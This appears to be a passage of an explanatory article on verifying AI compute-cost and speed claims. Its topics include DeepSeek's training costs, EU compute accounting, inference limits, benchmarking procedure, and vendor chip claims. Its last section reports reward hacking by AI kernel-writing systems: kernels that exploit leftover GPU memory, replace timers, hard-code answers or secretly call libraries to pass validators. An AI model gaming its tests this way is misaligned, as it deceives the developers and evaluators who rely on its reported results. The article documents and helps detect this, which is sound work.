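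Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis in January 2025, called the $6 million headline figure wrong and compared it to quoting one part of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole. They estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created the company. These are an outside firm's estimates, and SemiAnalysis refers readers to its own model of the chip market for the details.

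The two figures are compatible. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting chips for the final run, while SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of a whole fleet, which DeepSeek and High-Flyer also use for other models, for serving customers and for trading. Training V3 used 2,048 GPUs, about 4% of that fleet, for eight weeks. The $5.6 million is the relevant figure for someone who wants to repeat the run with a known recipe, but someone who wants to start a rival laboratory should use SemiAnalysis' figures.

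### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

In January 2025 DeepSeek also released R1, a reasoning model that it built by training V3 further. The R1 paper did not mention compute at first. Patel and colleagues suspected DeepSeek left it out deliberately, because the number would reveal more GPUs than the public story suggested. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training cost about $1 million.

A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. The arithmetic is consistent. For example, 512 GPUs running for 198 hours use about 101,000 GPU-hours, which matches the figure listed for R1-Zero, a preliminary model. The total excludes preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100 GPUs and the training of V3.

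Epoch AI's guess was 3.4 times too high, which is respectable given how little information it had. The utilisation check shows a bigger problem. Epoch AI had estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero. To do that much in 101,000 GPU-hours, the chips would have had to run at 169% of their 16-bit peak, so either the hours are too low or the FLOP estimate is too high.

The FLOP estimate is more likely to be wrong. Epoch AI assumed that R1-Zero wrote 65,536 practice answers in each training step, and identified this as its largest source of uncertainty. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step for a smaller model that it trained in a similar way. If R1-Zero used the same number, its training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, at a utilisation of just over 1%. Epoch AI had considered even 5% unrealistically low, but this kind of training consists largely of generating text, which can leave most of a chip's arithmetic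 capacity idle. Epoch AI's dollar figure was probably close because it overestimated both the FLOP and the utilisation, and the two errors partly cancelled.

### What a figure should count

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for laws that depend on such figures:

1. Count all the computing and technical costs that went into a project, including failed attempts.
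2. Leave out open models and data that the developer got from others for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the rules regularly.

The sixth principle is there because a developer can trade money for compute, or the reverse. Text written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while text generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot of it.

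Casper and colleagues use V3 as their example of a count that is too narrow. DeepSeek improved V3 with the outputs of a stronger model from its R1 series, but did not include the cost of training that model. They conclude that the true cost was much greater than $6 million. The later figures suggest that this omission was small, since R1's extra training would add only 5%, but this is only a rough guide because DeepSeek did not say which R1 model it used. Failed experiments could easily have added more. SemiAnalysis' $1.6 billion would not count under these principles, however, because Casper and colleagues exclude hardware purchases and labour.

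The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set a different boundary for what developers should count when they check whether a model has crossed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission released the final version on 18 July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

| Activity | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | In DeepSeek's $5.6 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
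| Final training run | Count | Count | Yes |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Count | Leave out | No |
| Training a teacher model | Count | Leave out | No |
| Generating private training data, including discarded samples | Count | Count | Not stated |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | Count | Leave out | Yes, as GPU time |
| Training of another developer's open model, used as a starting point | Leave out | Count | Does not apply |
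| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Leave out | Count | Not stated |

The Commission's general rule is to count compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This suits a threshold meant to identify capable models, since a failed experiment does not make the final model more capable. But a developer could use a lot of compute to train a private teacher model, then train a student on its answers and count only the compute used to generate those answers and train the student. Casper and colleagues' approach closes this gap but makes the bookkeeping harder. They admit that it is often unclear which model basic research should count towards.

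Itemised reports would help under either approach, and some small projects already publish them. *DeepLoop* (2026) lists about 3,700 GPU-hours for its main language-modelling results and about 7,000 more for experiments left out of the paper, so the first number alone omits about two thirds of the total. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) reports 2,020 GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each. It also notes that some early jobs left no central log, that another way of counting gives a total 6% higher, and that the total excludes a warm-up period for which nobody recorded GPU use.

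"GPU-hours" needs a definition, since a project may hold a chip without using it. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports both the time allocated and the time measured in training steps. The allocated time was 13% longer for its mathematics experiment and 1–2% longer for a puzzle experiment.

### What European law requires of an estimate

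The Commission lets developers either use the formula from the start of this section or multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak rate and the average utilisation. Every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so training in 8-bit numbers does not reduce the total.

The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. This margin is wide enough to allow for a guess at utilisation. If DeepSeek had known only its GPU-hours and assumed 30% utilisation, it would have estimated 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pre-training. The better figure, which includes attention, is 3.7 × 10²⁴, so the estimate would have been just inside the margin.

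A developer could report 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the estimate would be within the same margin even though the model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's threefold range is too wide for an outsider to settle such a case. The Commission can settle it because it can request information from developers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

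A company that modifies someone else's model can also acquire legal duties. The guidelines' main indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. A third of V3's pre-training compute is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 would have used slightly less than that even if the chips had run at their full 8-bit peak for all 147,000 chip-hours. An outside company could therefore have turned V3 into a leading reasoning model without meeting the indicator.

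### The speed limit for generating text

Training keeps a chip's arithmetic units fairly busy because the chip processes many tokens at once. When a model writes an answer, it has to finish each token before it starts the next. For every token, the chip must read all the active parameters from its memory, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. The limit for a single user is therefore

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

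A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. A chip that reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory can generate at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, tokens per second for one user, because it must read all the parameters for each token. That read takes 21 milliseconds, while an H100 at its 16-bit peak would do the arithmetic in only 0.14 milliseconds. A chip with twice the peak arithmetic rate and the same memory would be no faster for that user.

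If a company claims 200 tokens per second for one user on this chip, the reader should ask how the setup differs from the one assumed here. Storing the parameters at 4 bits doubles the limit from 48 to 96 tokens per second. A mixture of experts reads only its active parameters when serving one user, so V3 at 8 bits would read 37 GB per token instead of 671 GB. Splitting the model across several chips combines their bandwidth, but the chips then have to exchange data.

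Batching raises total throughput because the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every user in the batch. With 20 users, the limit would be 20 × 48 = 960 tokens per second if the parameters were all the chip had to read. But it also has to read each user's cache, the stored results from the conversation so far. Zhao and colleagues put this cache at 328 KB per token of conversation for Qwen-2.5 72B, a model of about this size, and 70 KB for V3.

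With Qwen's cache and 1,000 tokens of conversation per user, the 20 users add 6.6 GB to each step, and each user's limit falls to 44 tokens per second. With 10,000 tokens each, they add 66 GB, the limit falls to 25 tokens per second, and the chip needs about 136 GB of memory. A throughput claim is therefore hard to judge without the number of users and the length of their conversations. At small batch sizes, batching also helps mixtures of experts less, because different users' tokens need different experts and the chip has to read more of the model.

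Memory, the network between chips and arithmetic each limit how fast a model can generate tokens, and the lowest of the three limits sets the maximum speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate the network limit for V3, with each chip handling about 32 tokens at a time. In their set-up, sending the tokens to their experts and back takes at least 0.24 milliseconds per layer. Over 61 layers this adds up to 14.8 milliseconds, which allows at most about 67 tokens per second for each user. The same calculation gives about 1,200 on NVIDIA's GB200 rack, whose links are 18 times faster, though Zhao and colleagues stress that nobody has tested that figure. Epoch AI says arithmetic becomes the limit for V3 in long conversations, because its small cache takes extra calculation to use.

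Speculative decoding is a legitimate way to exceed the memory limit. A small, fast model (or an extra layer of the main one) guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Each correct guess yields an extra token without reading the parameters again. V3 can guess one token ahead, and Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of the guesses are right. Each pass should then produce 1.8 to 1.9 tokens, which fits the reported 1.8-fold speedup. In the 70 GB example, the same gain would raise the limit from 48 to about 86 tokens per second.

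The gain depends on how predictable the text is, so a seller could choose a favourable test. A claimed speed above the simple memory limit is therefore a reason to ask what text was used and what share of the guesses were correct, but it doesn't prove the claim false. A claimed speed below every limit may still be false, because real systems usually run well below these limits, and only a measurement can show how far below.

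## Rerunning a speed measurement

Measuring a speed is often cheap. Renting one H100 for eight hours costs about $12 at the price given earlier, and that is enough time to test many claims about a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. Most of the work goes into making the measurement fair.

### The procedure

1. Fix the task and the required quality of the output. A program can be fast because it does less, for example by rounding more coarsely or stopping early. Choose the inputs and a minimum score before timing anything, and check that both programs reach it. If their answers differ by more than rounding can explain, they are doing different jobs.

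2. Choose the fastest baseline that people could really use, and tune it. It should get as much tuning as the new method. A baseline that runs far below its known speed is a warning sign. An H100 that manages only 200 TFLOP/s on large 16-bit matrix multiplications, where Patel and colleagues got 720, probably has bad settings.

3. Match the precision, the batch size and the number of chips. Any of these can change the result more than the method under test. If the winner changes with the batch size, one ratio cannot describe the comparison, and the tester should publish the whole curve.

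4. Record the versions of the driver, the libraries, the serving program and the model, along with all settings and the date. Without this record, nobody can explain why the same command gives a different number a month later.

5. Warm up. The first run often includes compiling the program and reserving memory, so it can take many times as long as the next. Discard runs until the times stop falling. If users would pay this start-up cost for every job, report it separately.

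6. Wait for the accelerator to finish before stopping the clock. The server's ordinary processor (CPU) puts work in the accelerator's queue and moves on at once, so a careless timer measures only the queueing. A synchronisation command makes the CPU wait. An impossible speed gives this mistake away. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes an H100 at least 1.1 milliseconds, so a reading of 0.02 milliseconds implies 56 times the chip's peak.

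7. Log the clock speed, temperature and power. A chip slows its clock when it gets too hot or reaches its power limit. If the clock falls from 1.9 to 1.6 GHz, a job limited by arithmetic takes 19% longer. Running times that creep upwards during a test suggest that this is happening, and a very short test may miss it.

8. Repeat the measurement, alternating between the two programs so that any drift affects both. Restart the programs now and then, and use a second machine if there is one, because repetitions in one session share the same conditions. Times that fall into two separate groups usually mean that something else was using the machine.

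9. Report the median and the spread. Suppose the baseline takes 100 milliseconds and the new program 90, and each varies by 4% either way. The speedup is 1.11, but single pairs of runs could give anything from 1.03 to 1.20.

### Timing part of a training run

A tester can estimate how long a full training run would take by timing a short part of it and scaling up. At the speed DeepSeek reports for V3, its 2,048 GPUs processed 11.4 billion tokens an hour. Someone with the training code and a similar cluster could check that speed in one hour, for about $4,100 at $2 per GPU-hour.

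Such a test would show that the hardware can train this model at the claimed speed. It would not show that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that the cluster kept up that speed for eight weeks despite breakdowns and restarts, or that the finished model is as good as DeepSeek reports. A test on fewer chips proves less, because it leaves out much of the communication between chips in the full cluster.

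The same caution applies to methods that claim to speed up training. If a method makes each training step 1.3 times faster but the model needs 20% more steps to reach the same quality, a short test will show a speedup of 1.3, while training to that quality is only 1.08 times faster.

### Weak baselines and uncounted set-up

Suppose a new program needs 4 seconds to set up and 6 seconds to do a job. A well-tuned baseline takes 12 seconds and needs no set-up, and the same baseline with poor settings takes 48. These times support four different speedups:

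| | Set-up counted | Set-up left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | 1.2 | 2 |
| Poorly tuned baseline | 4.8 | 8 |

The fair speedup for a single job is 1.2, but a careless tester could report 8 even if every timing were accurate. Leaving out the set-up time is reasonable when users set up once and then run many jobs. Over 1,000 jobs, the new program takes 6,004 seconds and the tuned baseline takes 12,000, a speedup of almost exactly 2.

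These tricks are older than AI accelerators. In 1991 David Bailey, a computer scientist at NASA, published a satirical list called *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results on Parallel Computers*. He advised readers to compare their 32-bit results with other people's 64-bit results, to present the speed of a program's inner loop as the speed of the whole program, and to use unoptimised code as the baseline. Another of his suggestions was to project results to a full system, as AMD did in 2026.

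### Speed claims in topology optimisation

*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) measured how much the baseline matters in one engineering field. Topology optimisation decides where to put material so that a part is, for example, as stiff as possible. A classical program calculates how a layout bends under load, moves some material and repeats. Machine-learning methods can be much quicker, and the median speedup claimed in a sample of the field's papers was 24.5 times.

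Yang and Wang reran the released code of eight methods on one workstation and studied two of them in depth. One was Optimize Any Topology (OAT), which generates designs in the way that image generators produce pictures. Its speedup on a 256 × 256 grid shrank with each correction:

| Comparison | OAT's speedup |
|---|---|
| Times published in OAT's paper | 134 |
| Both released programs on the same workstation | 78.6 |
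| Classical program with a more efficient equation solver | 18.6 |
| Same, timed only until its design was as good as OAT's | 3.47 |

The new solver left the optimisation algorithm and the number of repetitions unchanged. All its components were public before OAT appeared, so OAT's developers could have used them. The last correction matters because the classical program kept improving its design long after many of its layouts were as stiff as OAT's. Yang and Wang stress that the published times contain no error.

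The final 3.47 is a rough figure. Yang and Wang found the matching point by looking back over completed runs, which favors the classical program, since a real user would not know when to stop. But they built the classical program for their own GPU and ran OAT without the batching and compilation that its released script uses, so OAT may have been less thoroughly tuned. They also used only five test problems, and the classical program matched OAT on three of them. With 25 problems and a different matching rule, they got results between 1.5 and 3.5.

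On a smaller grid, whether OAT was faster depended on the hardware running the classical program. OAT was slower than the GPU version but nearly twice as fast as a CPU version.

The other method they studied in depth, HGTO, uses a neural network to represent the design as a graph. It was faster than its developers' own classical code by factors of 4.9 and 10.8 on the two largest problems. Yang and Wang then ran the same classical algorithm on a GPU, and HGTO took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the GPU version to reach a given quality on all six problems.

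Of the six remaining methods, two kept their advantage and two allowed no fair comparison. The speedup for a network that estimates how well materials conduct heat fell from at least 2,280 times to 3.6 times. VoroTO, which designs fine cellular structures, had a claimed speedup of 20,775 times, but its developers had projected the classical program's running time instead of measuring it. On a GPU, the classical program reached the same quality 4.7 times faster than VoroTO.

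One of the two speedups that survived the rerun was still about 16,000-fold over its paper's classical code. That code analyses the structure more than 4,600 times for each design, and Yang and Wang did not test whether a better algorithm would need fewer analyses. A speedup that survives a rerun against the original baseline may therefore still depend on that baseline being weak.

Training OAT and generating its data also take time up front. OAT would have to produce up to 5.3 million designs to save that much time.

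### What a speed claim should report

Yang and Wang also used language models to examine 28 papers that make speed claims. The models judged that 8 of them compared designs of unequal quality, while Yang and Wang counted 11, so these judgments are not very reliable. The gaps in reporting are clearer. None of the papers described its timing procedure in full, and 15 did not give enough detail to tell whether the classical program was efficient.

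They propose a minimum report with six items that are easy to adapt to other fields. The last column gives possible equivalents for a chip that serves a language model.

| Item | What Yang and Wang ask for | Equivalent for a chip serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Formulation, update rule, filter, equation solver, stopping rule | Rival chip, its serving program and how the tester tuned it |
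| Hardware | CPU and GPU, threads, precision | Type and number of chips, precision, power limit |
| Timing | Set-up, post-processing, warm-up, repetitions, statistic used | The same, plus number of users and length of prompts and answers |
| Quality | Common quality measure, constraints, failures, point of comparison | Test scores on both chips, failed requests, speed for each user |
| Offline cost | Data generation, training, hardware, uses needed to break even | Time spent converting and tuning the model |
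| Files | Code, model weights, timing scripts, software environment | The same |

### AMD's estimate for Venice

In June 2026 AMD estimated that a rack of its forthcoming Venice processors would do 3.3 times as much work as a rack of NVIDIA's Vera processors. Both are CPUs, which run the databases, web servers and other ordinary software that AI agents rely on. A footnote to AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) says that the results come from modelled racks. AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) explains the model in enough detail for a reader to examine its parts.

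AMD made its comparison without measuring Vera or testing a physical rack. For Vera, it multiplied its own earlier results for Grace, NVIDIA's previous server CPU, by 1.63, which is Vera's average gain over Grace in selected tests by the hardware website Phoronix. For Venice, it multiplied the results of its current 192-core processor, Turin, by about 1.7, a figure based on a standard benchmark and internal tests. It then estimated how many servers fit within 100 kilowatts, using the processors' rated power and estimates for the other components.

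All six of AMD's workload results rely on the factor of 1.63, so they are not independent, although AMD writes that its lead holds across the six workloads and doesn't depend on one favourable benchmark. In four of them, Venice's score is also Turin's score multiplied by the same 1.39, the assumed gain per server after allowing for Venice's higher power use. Those four results therefore add no separate evidence about how much faster Venice is than Turin.

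Venice would still lead if the Vera factor were considerably higher. If Vera were twice as fast as Grace on these workloads, the lead would fall from 3.3 to 2.7, and Vera would have to be 5.4 times as fast as Grace to close the gap. The lead also depends on how a rack is defined. AMD's own density table lists about 22,500 cores for a Vera rack and more than 36,000 for a Venice rack, a ratio of 1.6, while the 100-kilowatt model uses 2.08. With the smaller ratio and the same speed per core, the lead would be about 2.5.

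The old Grace results are a bigger concern, because any mistake in them carries over to Vera. According to TechSpot, Phoronix found that Vera beat both Intel's and AMD's server processors on most workloads. In AMD's model, a two-processor Turin server does 2.8 times the work of a Vera server. Different workloads may explain much of this contradiction. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* says that NVIDIA tightly restricted which tests Phoronix could run and which comparisons it could make. AMD used Phoronix's comparison of Vera with Grace, but not its comparison of Vera with AMD's own chips.

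AMD had measured Grace, Turin and an Intel processor, and an outsider could rerun those tests with a power meter and free programs such as NGINX and Redis. Nobody outside AMD could test Venice in June, and Phoronix had needed NVIDIA's permission to test Vera. AMD says its estimates are meant to show a direction and are not measured rack benchmarks. Buyers should give the 3.3 figure little weight until someone tests both chips on the same workloads.

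### OpenAI's results for Jalapeño

OpenAI had a working chip to measure. Jalapeño is its first accelerator, designed to serve language models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's chips at peak throughput. OpenAI divided each chip's throughput by its rated power: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying by the same ratings recovers the throughput per chip:

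| Model | Rival | Jalapeño's lead per rated kilowatt | Tokens per second per chip, Jalapeño | Tokens per second per chip, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9 | 59,800 | 54,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 1.7 | 13,700 | 16,500 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5 | 12,700 | 16,600 |

Per chip, the GB300 leads Jalapeño by 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead at 20–25%. Jalapeño leads per chip only on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own model, and there OpenAI compared it with the older GB200 and published no GB300 figure.

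Power is still a sensible basis for comparison, because OpenAI is short of electricity for its data centres, not of money or floor space (Shan, Xie and Nanos, *OpenAI Jalapeño*, 2026).

A chip's actual power draw can differ from its rating. OpenAI measured at most 550 watts for Jalapeño on these workloads but gives no measurement for the GB300. The missing measurement is unlikely to explain Jalapeño's lead, because on DeepSeek R1 a GB300 would have to draw less than 660 watts, under half its rating, to match a Jalapeño drawing 550. Chip power also leaves out the network, CPUs and cooling. Shan and colleagues counted all the power the site draws and still found Jalapeño ahead of NVIDIA's GB200 generation in almost all scenarios.

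The appendix reports a much larger ratio, measured at 169 tokens per second for each user. At that speed, Jalapeño produced 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 on DeepSeek R1. That was the GB300's fastest speed in the test, and its throughput there was 1% of its maximum. The ratio is useful to someone who needs exactly that speed, but it is a poor guide to how the chips compare at ordinary settings. For a single user who wants fast responses, a better summary is that Jalapeño reached 700 tokens per second and the GB300 reached 169.

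OpenAI's main comparison turned off speculative decoding on both systems. That is fair, but NVIDIA's customers commonly use speculative decoding. TechRadar reports that Jalapeño's peak advantage falls to about 1.5 times when the GB300 predicts several tokens at a time. Jalapeño did not yet use this technique and would probably gain from it too.

Shan and colleagues watched test runs in OpenAI's laboratory that used InferenceX, the public benchmark their firm SemiAnalysis maintains. They also confirmed that the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were about the same as on NVIDIA's chips. These checks make an invented result unlikely and rule out the crudest kind of shortcut in the calculations. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and nobody ran the full benchmark. The tests used single prompts of about 8,000 tokens with answers of about 1,000, which are easier to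 tune for than the long exchanges of AI agents.

They also object to the chip chosen for comparison. NVIDIA's Rubin uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño and had begun shipping in August, when Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. They compared the two chips using Rubin's July results and found that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt but about the same number per dollar. Both chips' software was immature, and OpenAI had more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some response speeds in less than two weeks, so any such comparison needs to state when the results were measured.

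An outsider can rent a GB200 or GB300 and repeat the NVIDIA measurement in each ratio. Only OpenAI can repeat the Jalapeño measurement, and it plans to install the chips in its own data centres. For now, the results are good evidence that Jalapeño is efficient on these three models, but weak evidence about anything else.

### Four rented H200s

Renting chips can also test a claim about cost, but the result depends on how busy the chips are. Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, reports that a firm paid $13,200 a month for the GPUs, double its bill for Anthropic's Claude. The set-up was also no cheaper than DeepSeek's own list price.

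The test does not refute a claim about list prices. *Replacing Claude with DeepSeek V4 in Claude Code*, for example, gets a factor of 80 by pricing the same number of tokens at the rates for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone can check that with the two price lists. A firm that runs the model itself, though, pays for hardware by the month, whether or not it sends any tokens.

The rental price affected how the two monthly bills compared. Four GPUs for a 730-hour month make 2,920 GPU-hours, so the firm paid $4.52 per GPU-hour. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a retail price of $2.05. At that price, the bill would have been about $6,000, slightly less than the roughly $6,600 the firm paid for Claude. The bills alone are not enough to work out how much of the cost came from idle chips, because that depends on how many tokens the firm processed.

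No realistic rental price would have made the set-up 80 times cheaper. One eightieth of the Claude bill is about $83, which rents four H200s for less than five hours at the firm's price. To save that much, the firm would have had to finish a month's work in that time and then return the chips. If it had rented them by the month and finished that quickly, the chips would have sat idle more than 99% of the time.

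SemiAnalysis' measurements show how strongly the cost per token depends on how busy the chips are. An H200 running DeepSeek R1 processes 982 tokens per second when each user receives 50 per second. At the firm's rental price, four of them, busy all month, would process 10.3 billion tokens at $1.28 per million. If they were busy a tenth of the time, each million would cost $12.80, because nine tenths of the bill would pay for idle chips. (R1 at 8 bits is too large for four H200s, so this illustrates the effect and does not estimate the firm's costs.) Faster responses also raise the cost. In SemiAnalysis' table, a million tokens cost $0.24 at 30 tokens per second for each user and $1.36 at 100.

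In *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, the research centre imec gave 64 coding tasks to models running on its own, rented and commercial hardware, and found a similar dependence on how heavily the hardware is used. The best commercial model solved 40 of the tasks, while a smaller model that fits on one GPU solved about a third of the 64, or roughly 21. The smaller model would therefore have to cost about half as much per attempt to match the commercial model's cost per solved task. The largest open model solved as many tasks as the commercial one but needed a server with eight B200 GPUs, which a small team would struggle to keep busy.

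## Checking speedups claimed for code written by AI

The timing procedure for a rerun works for any program, but speedups for kernels written by language models need extra checks because of how developers select the kernels. A system typically generates many candidates for the same task. An automatic test, called a validator, compares each candidate's output with that of a trusted program, and the system keeps the fastest candidate that passes. Some developers also use the result as a reward in training, so that the model writes more kernels like those selected. Skipping work makes a program faster, so if the validator doesn't catch it, developers can easily report a false speedup. NIST, the United States' standards agency, uses the common term for this problem, reward hacking.

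Even a rare flaw can affect most of the results. Suppose one candidate in a hundred passes without doing the required computation, and the system generates 120 candidates per task. If the candidates are independent, about 70% of tasks will have at least one such candidate, which will probably be the fastest.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Many of these claims use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks released in February 2025. Each task is a short program in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and an AI model must write a faster version with the same output. *KernelBench* (2025) reported that models beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

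Later that month Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim that the system's kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. The typical gains were much smaller. Sakana's technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives a median speedup of 1.52 on the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, and 1.34 over all 250. The largest speedups, 50 and above, came from a few operations.

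Outsiders found the fault within days because Sakana had released the kernels for anyone to test. According to a TechCrunch article reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle mistake in the code and noted that Sakana's two benchmark runs disagreed. Another user, main_horse, found that some kernels used a memory fault in the test to avoid the correctness check.

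METR, which tests AI systems, describes a similar fault in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published six days before Sakana's report. The trusted program had left the right answer in the GPU's memory. The generated kernel then allocated memory for its own output, apparently received the same block, and returned the contents without calculating them. METR removed the result because it was far too fast. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that Sakana also threw out some early results because they reused output from a previous PyTorch run.

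By 24 February Sakana had admitted the fault, apologised and promised to revise its results. It also said the system could find other loopholes in the tasks themselves. Later that year Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a newer Sakana system on 200 of the tasks. More than 80 of these were flawed, and leaving them out cut the average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49.

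Two of the flawed tasks show that a kernel can give the right output and still have a misleading speedup:

- A kernel ran 51 times faster than PyTorch at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The PyTorch program did a full matrix multiplication, while the kernel only scaled each row. With 4,096 rows and columns, that is 17 million multiplications instead of 137 billion operations. A programmer could make the same change in PyTorch, so this is mostly a weak baseline.
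- Another kernel was 124 times faster at a task that ends with softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The list in this task has only one number, so its share is always 1, and the kernel had that answer written into it.

Extreme results like these can distort a mean. The second kernel alone would add 0.6 to the mean over 200 tasks. A median is much less sensitive to them, so Sakana's original median of 1.34 was a better guide than "10 to 100 times".

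AI-written kernels may bring gains despite this episode. METR removed 45 flawed tasks and still measured an average speedup of about 1.8 with OpenAI's o3-mini. But it counted every failed task as a speedup of 1, which raises the average, and it compared the kernels with plain PyTorch code.

### Other faults in automatic tests

Test inputs can be too similar to reveal that a kernel is wrong. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, report that GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its inputs unchanged, which is correct for KernelBench's random inputs because they all lie between 0 and 1, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues therefore also test each kernel with the inputs tripled, divided by 100, or reversed in sign. Reversing the signs exposes the false ReLU.

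The tolerance for rounding errors can be too loose. One KernelBench task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so each correct output is about 0.0000025. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) used a tolerance about four thousand times larger, so an output of all zeros would pass. Two kernels that skipped most of the work did pass, although nobody had trained the model against this test.

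Some programs interfere with the timing. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which collected kernels from AI agents, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common types were:

| What the program did | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated at a lower precision than the task required | 259 |
| Replaced the timer's functions so that they reported shorter times | 134 |
| Put work in a separate queue that the timer did not cover | 100 |
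| Stored answers during the correctness check and returned them during timing | 67 |

The baseline may matter more than any of these faults. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a mode called TF32, which speeds up 32-bit matrix multiplication by rounding more coarsely. A PyTorch user can switch it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard baseline leaves it off. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on and added their extra tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On tasks that combine several operations, the change of baseline accounted for almost all of the drop. The new baseline is fair as long as users can accept the coarser rounding. The models could not revise their kernels after seeing test results, so the study is weak evidence about agents that can.

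The same problem affects claims about whole systems. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), AI agents had two hours to make a language model run faster on one H100. The best agent averaged an 8.08x speedup over plain PyTorch. But vLLM, which is free, reached 4.05x with its default settings, so the agent was only about twice as fast. A simple automated search through the settings reached 11.53x in the same two hours.

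### Three questions about a kernel

A kernel can also produce the right output by calling existing code. *Kevin* (2025) found that a model in training often copied the reference program instead of writing a kernel. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes better-disguised versions, such as a program that calls the standard routine and then passes the result through a custom kernel that only copies it.

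Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KernelAudit*, built an audit to find out how well existing validators catch such faults. It asks three questions about each kernel:

1. Is the output right on all valid inputs? No test can cover them all, so the audit uses a schedule of 16 tests, including repeated calls. To set the tolerance, it runs the trusted program with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers and measures how much the results differ.
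2. Did the program do the work itself, or did it call a forbidden library? The audit replaces the results of suspicious library calls with random noise. If the final output changes, the kernel depended on the library. A second check looks for 23,666 known routines from two NVIDIA libraries.
3. Does the timing cover all the work? The audit checks whether the program has changed the timer and looks for work in separate queues.

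A kernel fails if the audit finds a violation on any of the three questions. If evidence is missing and there is no clear violation, the result is inconclusive.

Li and colleagues audited 716 candidates from seven collections and compared the results with six validators' decisions. The two largest collections came from CUDA-L1, another kernel-writing system, and from Sakana's CUDA Engineer. The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and left 147 undecided. Of the candidates that a validator had accepted and the audit could decide, 51.7% to 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the validator. The validators wrongly rejected 5.2% to 12.2% of the 172 that passed.

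The 716 candidates include 60 that Li and colleagues built to call forbidden libraries, but these have little effect on the result. Without those 60 and eight handwritten kernels, the failure rates are 49.7% to 63.8%.

Most failures involved library calls, which four of the six validators did not check for in the versions tested. A kernel that calls NVIDIA's own multiplication routine will give the right answer, so a validator that only compares outputs can't detect the call.

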